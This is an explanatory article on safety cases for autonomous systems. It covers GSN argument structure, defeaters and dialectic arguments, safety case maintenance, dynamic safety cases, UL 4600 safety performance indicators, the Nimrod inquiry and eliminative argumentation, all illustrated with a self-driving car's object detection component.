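# Dialectic safety arguments and operational defeaters for autonomous systems

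## What a safety case claims, and why a claim can stop being true

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Engineers write safety cases for railways, aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices, and in some of these industries a regulator must accept the case before the system may enter service. Engineers now also write them for autonomous systems, such as self-driving cars, which can make decisions without direct human control. A dialectic safety argument also records the challenges to it and the replies. An operational defeater is a challenge that engineers identify before deployment but that becomes valid only if certain evidence appears in service.

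Both ideas address the same weakness. Engineers finish the main argument before the system goes into operation, but the system may then run for years in conditions that nobody could fully test.

Older methods of assurance had no explicit argument at all. In *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (2015), Rushby describes how engineers investigated accidents, wrote down practices that would prevent a repeat, and afterwards documented that they had followed those practices. This works well for systems that resemble their predecessors. Some guidance still has traces of it: DO-178C, a guideline for software on commercial aircraft, lists 71 objectives for the most critical software but gives no explicit rationale for them. A safety case supplies the rationale, which matters most for new kinds of system, where there is little past experience to go on. (The broader term is "assurance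 case", which covers arguments of the same form about security or any other property.)

### Reading a safety argument

A safety case can claim only that a car is safe enough when it does certain things in certain places. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, define this operating context by a model of the domain in which the system operates, the capabilities it exercises autonomously, and the scenarios it has to handle. For road vehicles, much of this is called the operational design domain. They split the top of the safety case into two claims, that the system is safe inside its operating context and that it remains safe if it ends up outside. They also admit that "sufficiently safe" is very hard to define, partly because people may tolerate a different level of risk from an autonomous system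 than from a conventional one. The guidance covers only work done before deployment, not safety management during operation.

Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a community interest company in England, maintains the notation. The main elements, with examples from SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), are these:

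| Element | Shape | What the author puts in it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim | "System X can tolerate single component failures" |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | The reasoning that links a goal to the goals below it | "Argument by appeal to elimination of all hazards" |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to evidence | "Fault Tree for Hazard H1" |
| Context | Rounded box | Scope, definitions or background documents | "All identified system hazards" |
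| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement deliberately left without support | "All credible hazards have been identified" |

A solid-headed arrow runs from a claim down to whatever supports it, so the conclusion is at the top and the evidence at the bottom. A hollow-headed arrow links a goal or strategy to its context or assumptions.

A whole argument can depend on a single assumption, such as the one in the last row. An engineer who argues that a system is safe because all hazards have been eliminated assumes that the list of hazards is complete. If a hazard turns up that is missing from the list, the argument no longer supports its conclusion, even though the engineer eliminated everything on the list. SCSC adds that GSN only documents an argument and does not make it true.

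### One argument about a self-driving car

Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023), in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, give a simplified fragment of a safety case for a self-driving car on public roads. It concerns the object detection component, which identifies the things around the car, and a safety requirement that they call SR1. In outline:

- The object detection component, as implemented, addresses SR1.
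  - Testing evidence demonstrates that the component satisfies SR1.
    - The component passes the relevant test cases. (Evidence: test results.)
    - The test cases are sufficient to demonstrate SR1 within the car's operating context. (Evidence: test report.)
    - The test platform is sufficiently representative of the real vehicle. (Evidence: test report.)
  - The design and development of the component ensure that it can meet SR1.
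    - The machine-learning model satisfies its share of the safety requirements in the defined environment.
    - The design decisions are appropriate.
    - The development process is good enough to keep hazardous errors out.
    - The design contains no errors that could contribute to hazards. (Evidence: design review report.)

Every line is a goal, and the items in brackets are solutions. The fragment also includes two pieces of context, the definition of the operating context and the set of test cases. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy don't draw a strategy, though one could add "argument by testing and by quality of development" under the top goal. They also don't put a number on SR1, which is easiest to think of as a limit on how often the component may miss a pedestrian.

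Passing the tests means little if the tests were easy or if engineers ran them on a vehicle with different cameras. Of the three claims about testing, only the first, that the vehicle passed, is purely about the past, so it will stay true whatever happens later. The other two connect the test results to what will happen on the road, and they can stop being true.

### Why the argument falls short of proof

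In a deductive step, the supporting claims guarantee the conclusion, whereas in an inductive step they strongly support it but it could still be false. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) observe in *Assurance 2.0* that steps in current assurance arguments are often inductive. The car's argument is an example. Suppose the component passed every test, experts judged the tests sufficient, and reviewers found no fault in the design. The component could still miss a child in an odd costume on a wet evening, because no finite set of tests covers every scene a car will encounter.

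How much of this looseness to accept is a matter of dispute. Rushby wants the reasoning steps to be deductive, and argues as follows. Take a step in which the claims p₁ to pₙ suggest a conclusion c. If the step is any good, there must be some missing claim *a* that would turn the suggestion into an implication:

p₁ AND p₂ AND … AND pₙ SUGGESTS c

*a* AND p₁ AND p₂ AND … AND pₙ IMPLIES c

If the engineers know what *a* is, it would be irresponsible to leave it out, and if they don't, they can't estimate how much doubt it leaves. Rushby would rather they commit to a definite list of conditions, because reviewers can then challenge the list. But he accepts that the case as a whole stays inductive, because evidence about the real world is imperfect and there may always be a condition nobody thought of.

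For a system in service, much of the missing claim is about time. The test results support SR1 on the road only if the car, its software and the streets stay close enough to what they were during testing. In *Defeasible Reasoning*, the philosopher John Pollock calls this kind of inference temporal projection. He gives the example of someone standing between two clock towers who reads 2:45 on one clock, turns round, reads 2:45 on the other and reports that the clocks agree. The report relies on the first clock not having jumped in the meantime. That is a safe assumption over a second or two, but a safety case relies on the same kind of assumption over years.

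The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* explains that prediction also requires assuming a closed world, in which no unknown factor intervenes in time to upset the prediction. Public roads do not come close to meeting this assumption.

### What changes after deployment

Hawkins and Ryan Conmy conclude that a safety case inevitably rests on predictions and assumptions. Some of these are wrong from the start, though the error only shows in operation, and others become wrong after deployment. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy expect autonomous systems to go through more change in operation than other systems do, and there are reasons to expect this for each of the main ways a safety case can fail.

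The system itself may change, as when workshops replace sensors or developers update software. Retraining a learned model on new data can shift its responses to many kinds of input at once, including some that the old version handled well. With ordinary code, a reviewer can read the changed lines to see how far the effects reach. This is not possible with a retrained model, so a design review of the old model provides rather little evidence about the new one.

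The environment may also change. A city might redesign its crossings, a new type of scooter might become popular, or the operator might send the fleet into a region with snow. Human drivers adapt to most of these changes without much thought. An autonomous car has no driver to do this, and a learned detector can fail on images that differ from its training data.

A component can also perform worse than predicted even though nobody has changed it. Engineers generally measure a learned detector's performance by counting its errors on a sample of scenes. The error rate on the road may differ if the car meets different kinds of scenes or its camera is in a different condition. Components can also fail in ways nobody anticipated, and Hawkins and Ryan Conmy count such failures among the changes to expect in an autonomous system.

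Finally, unforeseen behaviour can emerge when parts of the system interact with one another or with people. Engineers can read a conventional controller's rules and work out some of the consequences in advance, but no engineer wrote the rules that a learned detector uses to tell a pedestrian from a lamp post. The detector's output then feeds into planning and braking, on a street where other people react to what the car does.

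### Rebuttals and defeaters

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin modelled arguments with this weakness in *The Uses of Argument* (1958), which heavily influenced the early development of GSN. Verheij (2009), in *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence*, explains the model with Toulmin's own example. Someone claims that Harry is a British subject. The datum, or ground for the claim, is that Harry was born in Bermuda. The warrant, the general rule that leads from datum to claim, is that a man born in Bermuda will generally be a British subject. Statutes provide the backing for that rule. Because the rule holds only generally, the claim needs a qualifier, so Harry is *presumably* a British subject. A rebuttal is an exceptional circumstance that would set the rule aside, such as Harry's parents being aliens.

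In another of Toulmin's examples, the exception arises only because time has passed. All of Jack's sisters had red hair when someone last looked, so his sister Anne presumably still has red hair, unless she has dyed it or gone white.

The car's argument has the same shape. The datum is that the component passed its tests, and the warrant is that a component which passes sufficient tests on a representative platform will generally do as well on the road. The changes described above are the rebuttals. GSN's core elements include no qualifier or rebuttal, and SCSC added a notation for challenges only in 2021. The closest core element is the assumption, since Rushby compares a rebuttal to a negated assumption. He regrets Toulmin's influence on the field because Toulmin gave up the principle that one can judge reasoning separately from its subject matter. That objection doesn't remove the need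 to write down exceptions, which Rushby's own approach also requires.

Pollock uses the word "defeater" for information that can require someone to give up a conclusion without giving up the premises. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that the conclusion is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that the support offered does not establish the conclusion, which may still be true. *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2012) applies the distinction to the argument that Harry is British because he was born in Bermuda. A rebutting defeater would be that Harry has renounced his British citizenship. An undercutting defeater would be that both his parents were aliens when he was born. His birth in Bermuda would then no longer show that he is British, but he may have become British later by living in the United Kingdom.

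For the car, a rebutting defeater would be a record from the fleet showing that the component misses pedestrians more often than SR1 allows. An undercutting defeater would be that the manufacturer has fitted a different camera since the tests. The component may work just as well with the new camera, or better. The trouble is that the test platform no longer represents the car, so the test results are no longer a reason to believe it. (Goodenough and colleagues add a third kind, the undermining defeater, for cases where a premise is itself false.)

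How much an undercutting defeater costs depends on how far the old evidence still bears on the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss a measure of this, which they credit to Kemeny and Oppenheim. Evidence e is worth something if it is more likely when the claim c is true than when c is false:

weight of evidence = (P(e | c) − P(e | ¬c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | ¬c))

Here P(e | c) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and P(e | ¬c) is the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. As an invented example, suppose a component would pass the tests with probability 0.9 if it meets SR1 and 0.1 if it does not. The weight is (0.9 − 0.1) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.8. Now suppose the new camera's images are so different that the old results carry no information about performance with it. Those results are then equally likely whether the claim is true or false, so the weight falls to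 zero. Bloomfield and Rushby also get zero in their example, where engineers validated their method of judging test outcomes against an earlier version of the system and the requirements have since changed. In most cases they advise against putting real numbers into the formula. They use it to make engineers ask whether the evidence distinguishes a true claim from a false one.

Goodenough and colleagues write the general form of such an inference as "if E then (usually) C unless R, S, T, …". The list of exceptions ends in dots because it is never complete. People may use a system in ways nobody imagined, or its surroundings may change.

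Foreseeing an exception helps little if the operator never learns that it has occurred. Collisions and near misses may reveal that a car is failing to detect pedestrians, but only after people have been put in danger. A change of camera may have no visible effect on the road. It appears in a workshop's records, possibly at another company, while the manufacturer's safety case remains as it was when the car entered service. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy warn that without sufficient monitoring, evidence that defeats part of a safety case can exist without the operator's knowledge, and the car will keep driving.

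## Keeping a safety case valid in service, 2001 to 2020

In the 1990s, British rules already required operators to keep their safety cases up to date. The Railways (Safety Case) Regulations 1994 required anyone who had prepared a case to revise it "whenever it is appropriate". A Ministry of Defence software standard called for a check against the case's assumptions whenever the deployment changed. Neither gave much advice on how to do this. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* (Kelly and McDermid, 2001) supplied a method based on GSN.

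Kelly and McDermid had discussed the problem with safety engineers at Rolls-Royce, which also funded their work at the University of York. Engineers did not always realise that a small change mattered. When they did, they had trouble tracing its consequences through a long text document, which often omitted the assumptions that the change had broken. Kelly and McDermid thought that even a system that never changed would almost certainly need its safety case updated once the operator had real data to compare with the predictions.

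### Following a challenge through the argument

The method has five steps. The engineer recognises a challenge, expresses it in terms of the argument, traces its effects, decides how to recover, and repairs the argument.

Kelly and McDermid's worked example is the system that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. One claim in the safety case is that the system responds within 5 seconds. Analysis of the code gives a worst-case response time of 2.7 seconds, and the slowest response in tests was 2.4 seconds. After the safety argument has been in use for some time, engineers find a flaw in the tool that analysed the code.

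Somebody has already recognised the challenge in this example, but Kelly and McDermid warn that recognising one can be extremely difficult. They describe a warning buzzer in British train cabs. The safety argument relies on the assumption, perhaps unstated, that drivers will act on the buzzer. If it sounds too often, drivers may learn to cancel it by reflex. The argument has then lost one of its premises, even though the equipment still works perfectly. Kelly and McDermid recommend routine monitoring and incident reporting to catch such changes, but they offer no procedure for working out what to look for.

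To express the challenge, the engineer looks at the argument's top-level requirements, evidence and context, where it depends on the outside world, and puts a cross through the challenged element. For the reactor, this is the solution that refers to the timing analysis results.

The engineer next follows the links in the diagram, using two rules:

- A challenge to a goal, strategy or solution may affect whatever it supports, whatever supports it, and its links to its context.
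- A challenge to a piece of context or an assumption may affect every element that refers to it and everything below those elements, because the lower elements inherit the context.

The reactor challenge spreads upwards from the analysis results to the 2.7-second claim, and from there to the claim that the system responds within 5 seconds. The engineer then notices that the tests still support the 5-second claim, with 2.6 seconds to spare.

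The same rules apply to the self-driving car. If a workshop fits a different camera, the change challenges the claim that the test platform represents the real vehicle and, in turn, the claim that testing demonstrates SR1. Moving the fleet to a snowy region challenges the definition of the operating context. If engineers attached that definition to the top goal, the challenge reaches every claim below that goal, including some that snow may not affect.

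Kelly and McDermid describe a software tool, the Safety Argument Manager, that finds all of these elements. They consider such a tool vital for all but trivially simple arguments. But the rules are deliberately pessimistic and give only the *potential* effect of a change. An engineer has to decide which effects are real, and Kelly and McDermid suggest writing down the reason for any decision that there is no impact. The diagram also omits some dependencies, because GSN doesn't record links between pieces of evidence. For instance, an analysis of how components fail may supply the numbers for a fault tree. The engineer must trace such links separately, before using the diagram.

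To recover, the engineer can generally weaken the requirement, restrict the context (by limiting where the system operates, for example), or find more evidence. For the reactor, the engineer could accept the loss and rely on the tests, but this would leave a weaker argument. Kelly and McDermid prefer to rerun the analysis with a corrected tool, since only the tool was at fault. Any recovery can cause further damage, so the engineer has to trace its effects too. Here, tracing them reveals an assumption about how long individual instructions take, which the new analysis must preserve.

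The repair then goes from the top down. If the new analysis gives 2.9 seconds, the 5-second claim still holds, but the 2.7-second claim needs a new number and the solution has to refer to the new results.

The reactor argument survives easily because it has a wide margin and two separate kinds of evidence. Kelly and McDermid recommend building both into an argument from the start. They compare the margin to a car's crumple zone and say the kinds of evidence should be independent. Independence could be hard to achieve for a learned object detector, since a new camera might undermine both the test results and the claims about the model. The reactor is only an illustration, and Kelly and McDermid did not measure whether engineers who use the method overlook fewer effects than those who don't.

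### Dynamic safety cases

Kelly and McDermid's method can begin only after someone has noticed a problem. Denney, Pai and Habli (2015) wanted safety management to be proactive. In *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*, they used an aviation example to describe a safety case that engineers keep re-evaluating during operation.

They proposed monitoring whether the assumptions made at design time still held. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, say that the 2015 work was the first to connect safety monitoring to actions that modify the argument. As an invented example, suppose the car's safety case assumes that visibility on its routes never falls below 50 metres. If a monitor records a lower reading, a rule marks the assumption as false and withdraws support from the claims that depend on it, or sends an engineer a list of evidence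 to re-examine.

Software could carry out some of these actions if the data, the claims and the links between them were in a form it could process. Denney, Pai and Habli therefore identified the elements that a formal version of their framework would need. *Design-time Specification of DMSC in Support of Run-Time Safety Assessment* later combined dynamic safety cases with modular ones and called for more automation, with software developing and assessing the case at run time, when the system may reconfigure itself.

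With a dynamic safety case, engineers update the argument as a normal part of running the system. In the traditional approach, as *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) describes it, they should rarely have to update an argument, and having to do so after operation begins means that it was invalid from the start.

The idea has been slow to reach practice. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, complain that the foundational research does not explain how to define the monitors, link violations to the safety case or respond to them. Buysse, Tloul and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots*, found practical applications scarce ten years after the original paper.

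Jaradat (2018), in *Contracts-based Maintenance of Safety Cases*, partly answers the question of where monitors should come from. A safety contract records what a component guarantees as long as certain conditions hold. Jaradat uses contracts to capture the thresholds of selected safety requirements, then compares the thresholds with data from operation. The thresholds therefore come from the design rather than from what an operator considers normal, though engineers still have to select the requirements.

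### Safety performance indicators

Underwriters Laboratories, a US standards organisation, issued UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, in April 2020. The standard contains criteria for assessing a safety case but does not prescribe the case's form or which technology to use, as Koopman's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* (2021) explains. It also leaves the meaning of "safe" partly to the developer. Koopman and Widen's *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) notes that under UL 4600 a vehicle is safe if its remaining risk is acceptable as defined by its own safety case.

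Feedback from the road is central to the standard and comes mainly from safety performance indicators (SPIs). Fratrik and Nneji (2020), presenting the standard to a mine safety partnership, said SPIs should show whether the system behaves safely, whether the assumptions in the safety case are true, and whether field data look as expected. When an SPI raises an alert, engineers find and fix the cause, and use what they learn to improve the vehicle, the safety case and the estimate of risk.

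The standard at first defined SPIs only as performance metrics specifically related to safety. Philip Koopman, a principal contributor to UL 4600, thought this was so general that people might apply the term to almost anything. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) proposed a stricter definition, which Ratiu and colleagues quote from the 2023 edition. Under this definition, an SPI compares a measured metric with a threshold and belongs to a claim in the safety case. The comparison is either true or false, and if it is false, so is the claim.

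Koopman and Kane give smooth cornering as an example of an ordinary performance metric. It matters to passengers but may have little to do with crashes. Even a metric that concerns safety isn't necessarily an SPI. If one camera misses 1% of objects, that number alone doesn't show whether the car is safe enough, because other sensors may detect what the camera misses. The miss rate becomes part of an SPI when the safety case claims that the camera misses no more than, say, 2% of objects, and engineers check the measured rate against that limit.

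The argument for attaching safety performance indicators (SPIs) to claims is that people writing a safety case can always overlook a reason why a claim could be false, or trust an assumption that does not hold on real roads. An SPI violation shows that something is wrong and, because the SPI belongs to a claim, where in the argument to look. A metric with no claim attached can get worse without anybody knowing whether the safety case is still valid.

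Some SPI violations may make the car shut down, but others are visible only in the records of the whole fleet. Koopman and Kane imagine a safety case that allows one incident of some type per 100 million km. A single incident doesn't show that the claim is false, since it may be the one the case allows. If incidents happen independently and at exactly the permitted rate, a fleet that drives 100 million km has a 63% chance of at least one and about a 2% chance of four or more. Four incidents in that distance would therefore be strong evidence against the claim, but four people may have been hurt by then.

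For this reason the standard distinguishes lagging indicators, which count harm and near misses, from leading indicators, which give earlier warning. In *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework*, Wagner and Carlan (2024) place crashes and broken traffic rules among the lagging indicators, which belong to claims near the top of the safety case. Sensor malfunctions and perception failures are leading indicators and belong to claims further down. Wagner and Carlan expect a vehicle to satisfy all its SPIs when it enters service, but the fleet has driven so little by then that this gives only low confidence. Developers gain confidence as the data accumulate. If they find a violation, they may even ground the fleet while they diagnose the cause.

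### What the current edition requires

The third edition appeared in March 2023 and added trucks, as UL Standards & Engagement announced in *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). It remains the current edition. Ratiu and colleagues identify the parts that deal with SPIs and related metrics:

| Part of UL 4600 | What developers have to do |
|---|---|
| 5.4.3.2 | Use SPIs to support evidence about aspects of the vehicle that are difficult to reproduce |
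| 5.6.1.3 | Use metrics to evaluate safety culture (highly recommended) |
| 6.5.1.3 | Estimate remaining risk from leading metrics, and recalibrate them against lagging ones (highly recommended) |
| 9.1.4.6.3 | Link SPI data to the configuration item they describe |
| 14.6.2.2 | Consider updating the SPIs when assessing the safety impact of a software update |
| 16.1.1 | Include SPIs in the safety case |
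| 16.2.1 to 16.2.5 | Define the SPIs, without relying on lagging ones alone |
| 16.3.1 | Collect SPI violations and metric data |
| 16.3.2 | Use SPI data to improve the vehicle |
| 16.3.3 | Use other data to check and improve how well the SPIs predict |

A developer who does all of this can still miss a false claim. Ratiu and colleagues note that although a violated SPI means its claim is false, a claim can also be false while its SPI is satisfied. For example, a car could stay within its limit for missed pedestrians on average across all journeys and still miss far too many at night.

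The true-or-false result is also rather crude, because a year without violations ought to count for something. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, therefore use SPI data to adjust the degree of confidence in a claim. They divide confidence into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. With r successes and s failures:

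belief = r / (r + s + W)

disbelief = s / (r + s + W)

uncertainty = W / (r + s + W)

W is usually 2, and a larger value means that uncertainty falls more slowly. Herd and colleagues use the example of a component that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In tests before deployment, it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. They then add some uncertainty by hand, because the test data may not be good enough to justify such precision.

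Herd and colleagues let confidence grow gradually while there are no violations and reduce it immediately when one occurs, accepting that the result is no longer an exact Bayesian probability. Adding new results to the old ones would make the system slow to react. Starting from those test results, fifty misses in a row would lower the expected detection rate only from 95.6% to 93.7%. Herd and colleagues tried their method in a simulator, where the software has the position of every cone and can count the ones the component misses. A car on a real road has no such list, so a developer would need another way to detect missed cones.

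### Who decides what to monitor

Hawkins and Ryan Conmy mention SPIs among the existing approaches to monitoring, and object that these approaches leave the choice of what to monitor largely to engineering judgement. They add that engineers often use whatever information happens to be available. They do not examine UL 4600 in any detail, and they cite the 2020 edition, although the third edition had come out six months before they presented their work.

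Part of the criticism of the standard is unfair. The current edition ties every SPI to a claim, doesn't allow developers to rely on lagging indicators alone, and requires them to check whether their SPIs predict anything. SPIs were already linked to the safety case in 2020, since Fratrik and Nneji's questions include whether the safety case's assumptions are true. A team that monitored only the data it already had would have trouble meeting these requirements.

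On the choice of indicators, though, Hawkins and Ryan Conmy are largely right. UL 4600 contains many examples of SPIs, but Ratiu and colleagues find that the reasons they contribute to safety often remain implicit. A safety case is usually too large for every claim to have an SPI, so somebody has to decide which claims go without. The standard's lists of things to consider help with this decision, but UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) says that the lists are not exhaustive and that design teams are expected to add to them. Ratiu and colleagues knew of no published argument pattern for using SPIs when they began to draft one.

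An engineer looking for an SPI in the car's safety case would probably think first of missed pedestrians, because SR1 is about detection and the number missed is an obvious measure of performance. A workshop's record of a changed camera is easier to overlook. Koopman and Kane's definition is broad enough to cover such a record, but an engineer has to think of it first. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's alternative also needs judgement, since people still have to imagine what could go wrong, but it makes them consider each element of the argument in turn, including those with no obvious number attached.

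## Putting the counter-argument into the safety case, 2009 to 2021

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a maritime reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe low in the fuselage, where the crew could not reach it and there was no automatic fire suppression. The manufacturers had finished a safety case for the aircraft eighteen months earlier.

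The *Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) investigated the loss and made 84 recommendations, of which the Ministry of Defence accepted 80. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) reports that the engineers and crews who worked with the aircraft had no part in writing the safety case, and very few of them knew it existed. Its writers had left 40% of the risks open or poorly mitigated, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. An extract from the review in *Normalisation of Deviance* (London Review of Books) adds that the safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. Those involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

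Thirty years of flying is evidence of safety, but it came from when the aircraft were younger and the air force used them less heavily. The fleet had flown much more since the late 1990s, and the ministry kept postponing its retirement. Fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s were evidence against the aircraft's safety, but they alarmed nobody, and people came to regard them as normal.

Haddon-Cave thought that military safety cases in general had become self-fulfilling prophecies. Their writers argued that an aircraft was safe, when they should have asked why its hazards might make it unsafe. He warned about GSN in particular. Its top goal is usually that the system is safe, so an engineer can start from that conclusion and work down to whatever supports it. He wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases", although he called them invaluable when used properly. He also recommended an article by Tim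 Kelly, who had worked on the maintenance method at York. Kelly observed that a safety case needs one person skilled at writing it and another skilled at challenging its assumptions, and that the second is too often missing.

### The charge of confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made a similar criticism. Hawkins's *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists the problems she identified, starting with confirmation bias. People who set out to show that a system is safe look for supporting evidence and tend to overlook or explain away the rest.

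SCSC's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) describes several related biases, one of which is especially dangerous once a system is in service. Engineers who have spent years on a safety case may reject new evidence because it contradicts what they already believe. In SCSC's example, a growing number of in-service failures casts doubt on an earlier numerical analysis, and the engineers dismiss that well-founded doubt without investigating it.

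Leveson's remedy was to make certification an attempt to show that the system is *unsafe*. SCSC replies that a purely negative exercise would be biased in the other direction. It would accept either a pair of opposing cases, like those of prosecution and defence in court, or one case in which both sides get equal effort. SCSC also points out that a safety case can succeed even if it fails to support its top claim, because people then know that nobody has yet shown the system to be safe.

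Leveson also made the bolder claim that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil production, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson questioned this in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. The comparison is weak in any case, since offshore drilling would be dangerous under any system of regulation. But defenders of safety cases are not in a much stronger position, because there is little good evidence on whether safety cases make systems safer. The argument over bias has therefore rested mostly on accident inquiries and on what psychologists know about human judgement.

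### Eliminative argumentation

If people naturally look for support, one answer is to make them look for doubts. In *Eliminative Induction*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein started from a different problem, which was that engineers had no agreed way to explain how much confidence a safety case deserves. They took Francis Bacon's 1620 proposal to establish a scientific theory by refuting the reasons it might be false, and developed it into a method called eliminative argumentation. *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) defines confidence as "absence of doubt", so it grows as engineers eliminate doubts.

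The method uses the three kinds of defeater introduced earlier, and each kind prompts a different question about the argument. For the self-driving car, the answers might look like this:

| Defeater | What it attacks | Question to ask | Possible answer for the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | A claim | Why might this be false? | The component misses people who are partly hidden by parked vans |
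| Undermining | A piece of evidence | Why might this evidence be wrong? | Staff labelled some of the test images incorrectly |
| Undercutting | An inference | How could the support be true and the conclusion false? | The test cases include no heavy rain |

An engineer tries to eliminate each defeater with evidence or further argument. A second team could address the labelling defeater by relabelling a sample of the images and comparing the results. That evidence can also be doubted, for example because both teams may have followed the same faulty instructions, so the process continues until the remaining doubts seem too small to pursue. The Software Engineering Institute's *Perfect Argument — Imperfect World* (2015) shows that even a mathematical proof can be examined this way. A proof may be flawless even if the model it describes does not match the real system.

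The obvious way for engineers to report progress is to count the defeaters they have eliminated, for example "8 of 10". This does not mean 80% confidence, because the fraction is not a probability.

Suppose that the two remaining defeaters are independent and that each has a 1% chance of being true. If nothing else can go wrong, the chance that neither defeats the claim is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%. If one of them instead has a 50% chance of being true, that falls to 0.99 × 0.5, or 49.5%, but the count of eliminated defeaters is still 8 of 10.

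The count also depends on how the engineers divide up their doubts. If they split one eliminated defeater about the camera into separate defeaters about the lens, the sensor and the mounting, the score rises to 10 of 12, or 83%, although nobody has learned anything new. If a colleague then thinks of a real problem the others had missed, the score drops to 10 of 13, or 77%, even though the team now understands the car better. A manager who set a target for the percentage would reward people for finding easy defeaters and ignoring hard ones.

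The count is still useful next to the list of doubts, because a reader can see which doubts remain and ask about them. The count cannot cover doubts nobody has listed, so the method depends on a complete list, just as an argument over hazards does.

BlackBerry QNX, which makes an operating system for safety-critical products, prepared six assurance cases from 2010 to 2016 with GSN and a Bayesian belief network, a model that combines probabilities for the different parts of an argument. In 2018 it used eliminative induction to certify the same product. The company says that the new approach is "still not quantitative" but appears to make the case more honest, because engineers can doubt the structure of the argument as well as the evidence. This is the company's opinion of its own work, and certification alone can't confirm it, since auditors had accepted the earlier cases too.

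### Indefeasibility and Assurance 2.0

In Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby instead kept the positive argument, in which engineers set out to show that the system is safe, and used defeaters to attack it. Their standard for a finished case is indefeasibility, a term from the theory of knowledge. Engineers must be sure that they have dealt with every doubt they identified, and that no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. This is less than certainty because some doubts will always remain, but the engineers must know about them and have made a conscious decision about each.

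The standard makes searching for defeaters part of preparing the safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby compare a defeater in an argument to a hazard in a system, and want engineers to look for defeaters as systematically as they look for hazards. They also suggest writing a "countercase", a full assurance case for the opposite of the top claim.

Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0*, work out what should happen when somebody raises a doubt. At first it may be as vague as "I think there's something missing here". The engineer attaches it to the suspect part of the argument and later either dismisses it or sharpens it into a specific defeater, with its own argument and evidence underneath. Every claim in the case, including those made by defeaters, is true, false or unsupported. The effect of a defeater depends on its status:

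| Status of the defeater's claim | Status of the claim it affects | What the engineers do next |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported: nobody has finished investigating it | Unsupported | Investigate |
| True: the defeater is sustained | Unsupported | Change the argument, and perhaps the system, or accept a residual risk |
| False: the defeater is refuted | Same as if nobody had raised the defeater | Keep the defeater as commentary, if it is useful |

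A sustained defeater normally makes the affected claim unsupported, not false. "If the tests are adequate, the car is safe" does not imply "if the tests are inadequate, the car is unsafe", and inferring the second from the first is the fallacy of denying the antecedent. The exception is an exact defeater, which states the exact opposite of the claim it attacks, so if either is true, the other is false. Bloomfield and colleagues use exact defeaters to fit eliminative argumentation into their framework.

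Their worked example is an electric light. The electrician who installed it argues that it works because the bulb, switch and wiring are all sound. Someone objects that these three claims are not enough, because the light could work today and fail soon. The objection has three branches, one for each part that might fail. The electrician answers the bulb branch with a second-level defeater, which is a defeater aimed at another defeater. He or she argues that the bulb is an LED and will last a long time, so the claim that it will soon wear out is false.

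The switch and wiring could still fail, and nobody has investigated either, so both the original objection and the claim that the light is all right remain unsupported. The electrician has to expand the argument to cover the future as well as the present, and a safety case in service must also cover both.

Bloomfield and colleagues let engineers accept a defeater as a residual risk if they can justify that it is tolerable, given its likelihood and the harm it could do. The software then treats the defeater as false, so it no longer blocks the case. Under these rules, an open risk like the Nimrod's would have left the top claim unsupported until somebody dealt with it. But the rules depend on engineers justifying these decisions well, and people who believed the aircraft was "safe anyway" might have accepted the risk as residual without much thought.

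In 2021 Bloomfield and other colleagues published argument templates for autonomous systems with machine-learning components. They included generic templates for defeaters and a template for a system with a safety monitor, which watches a learned component and can intervene. Obvious defeaters for such a monitor include that it might depend on the same camera as the component it watches, or that it might detect a problem too late for the car to stop.

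### How GSN shows a challenge

Engineers using GSN could once mark a "problem", drawn in the same shape as a goal but in a different colour or shading. SCSC gives the example of an in-service trial with several failures that contradicted the predictions of a fault tree. Engineers could attach a problem to a goal only as context, and there were no rules for what followed from it. SCSC now discourages the symbol, and version 3 of the standard added a proper notation for challenges. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard* (2021), a set of slides about the changes, refers directly to Haddon-Cave's criticism of bias.

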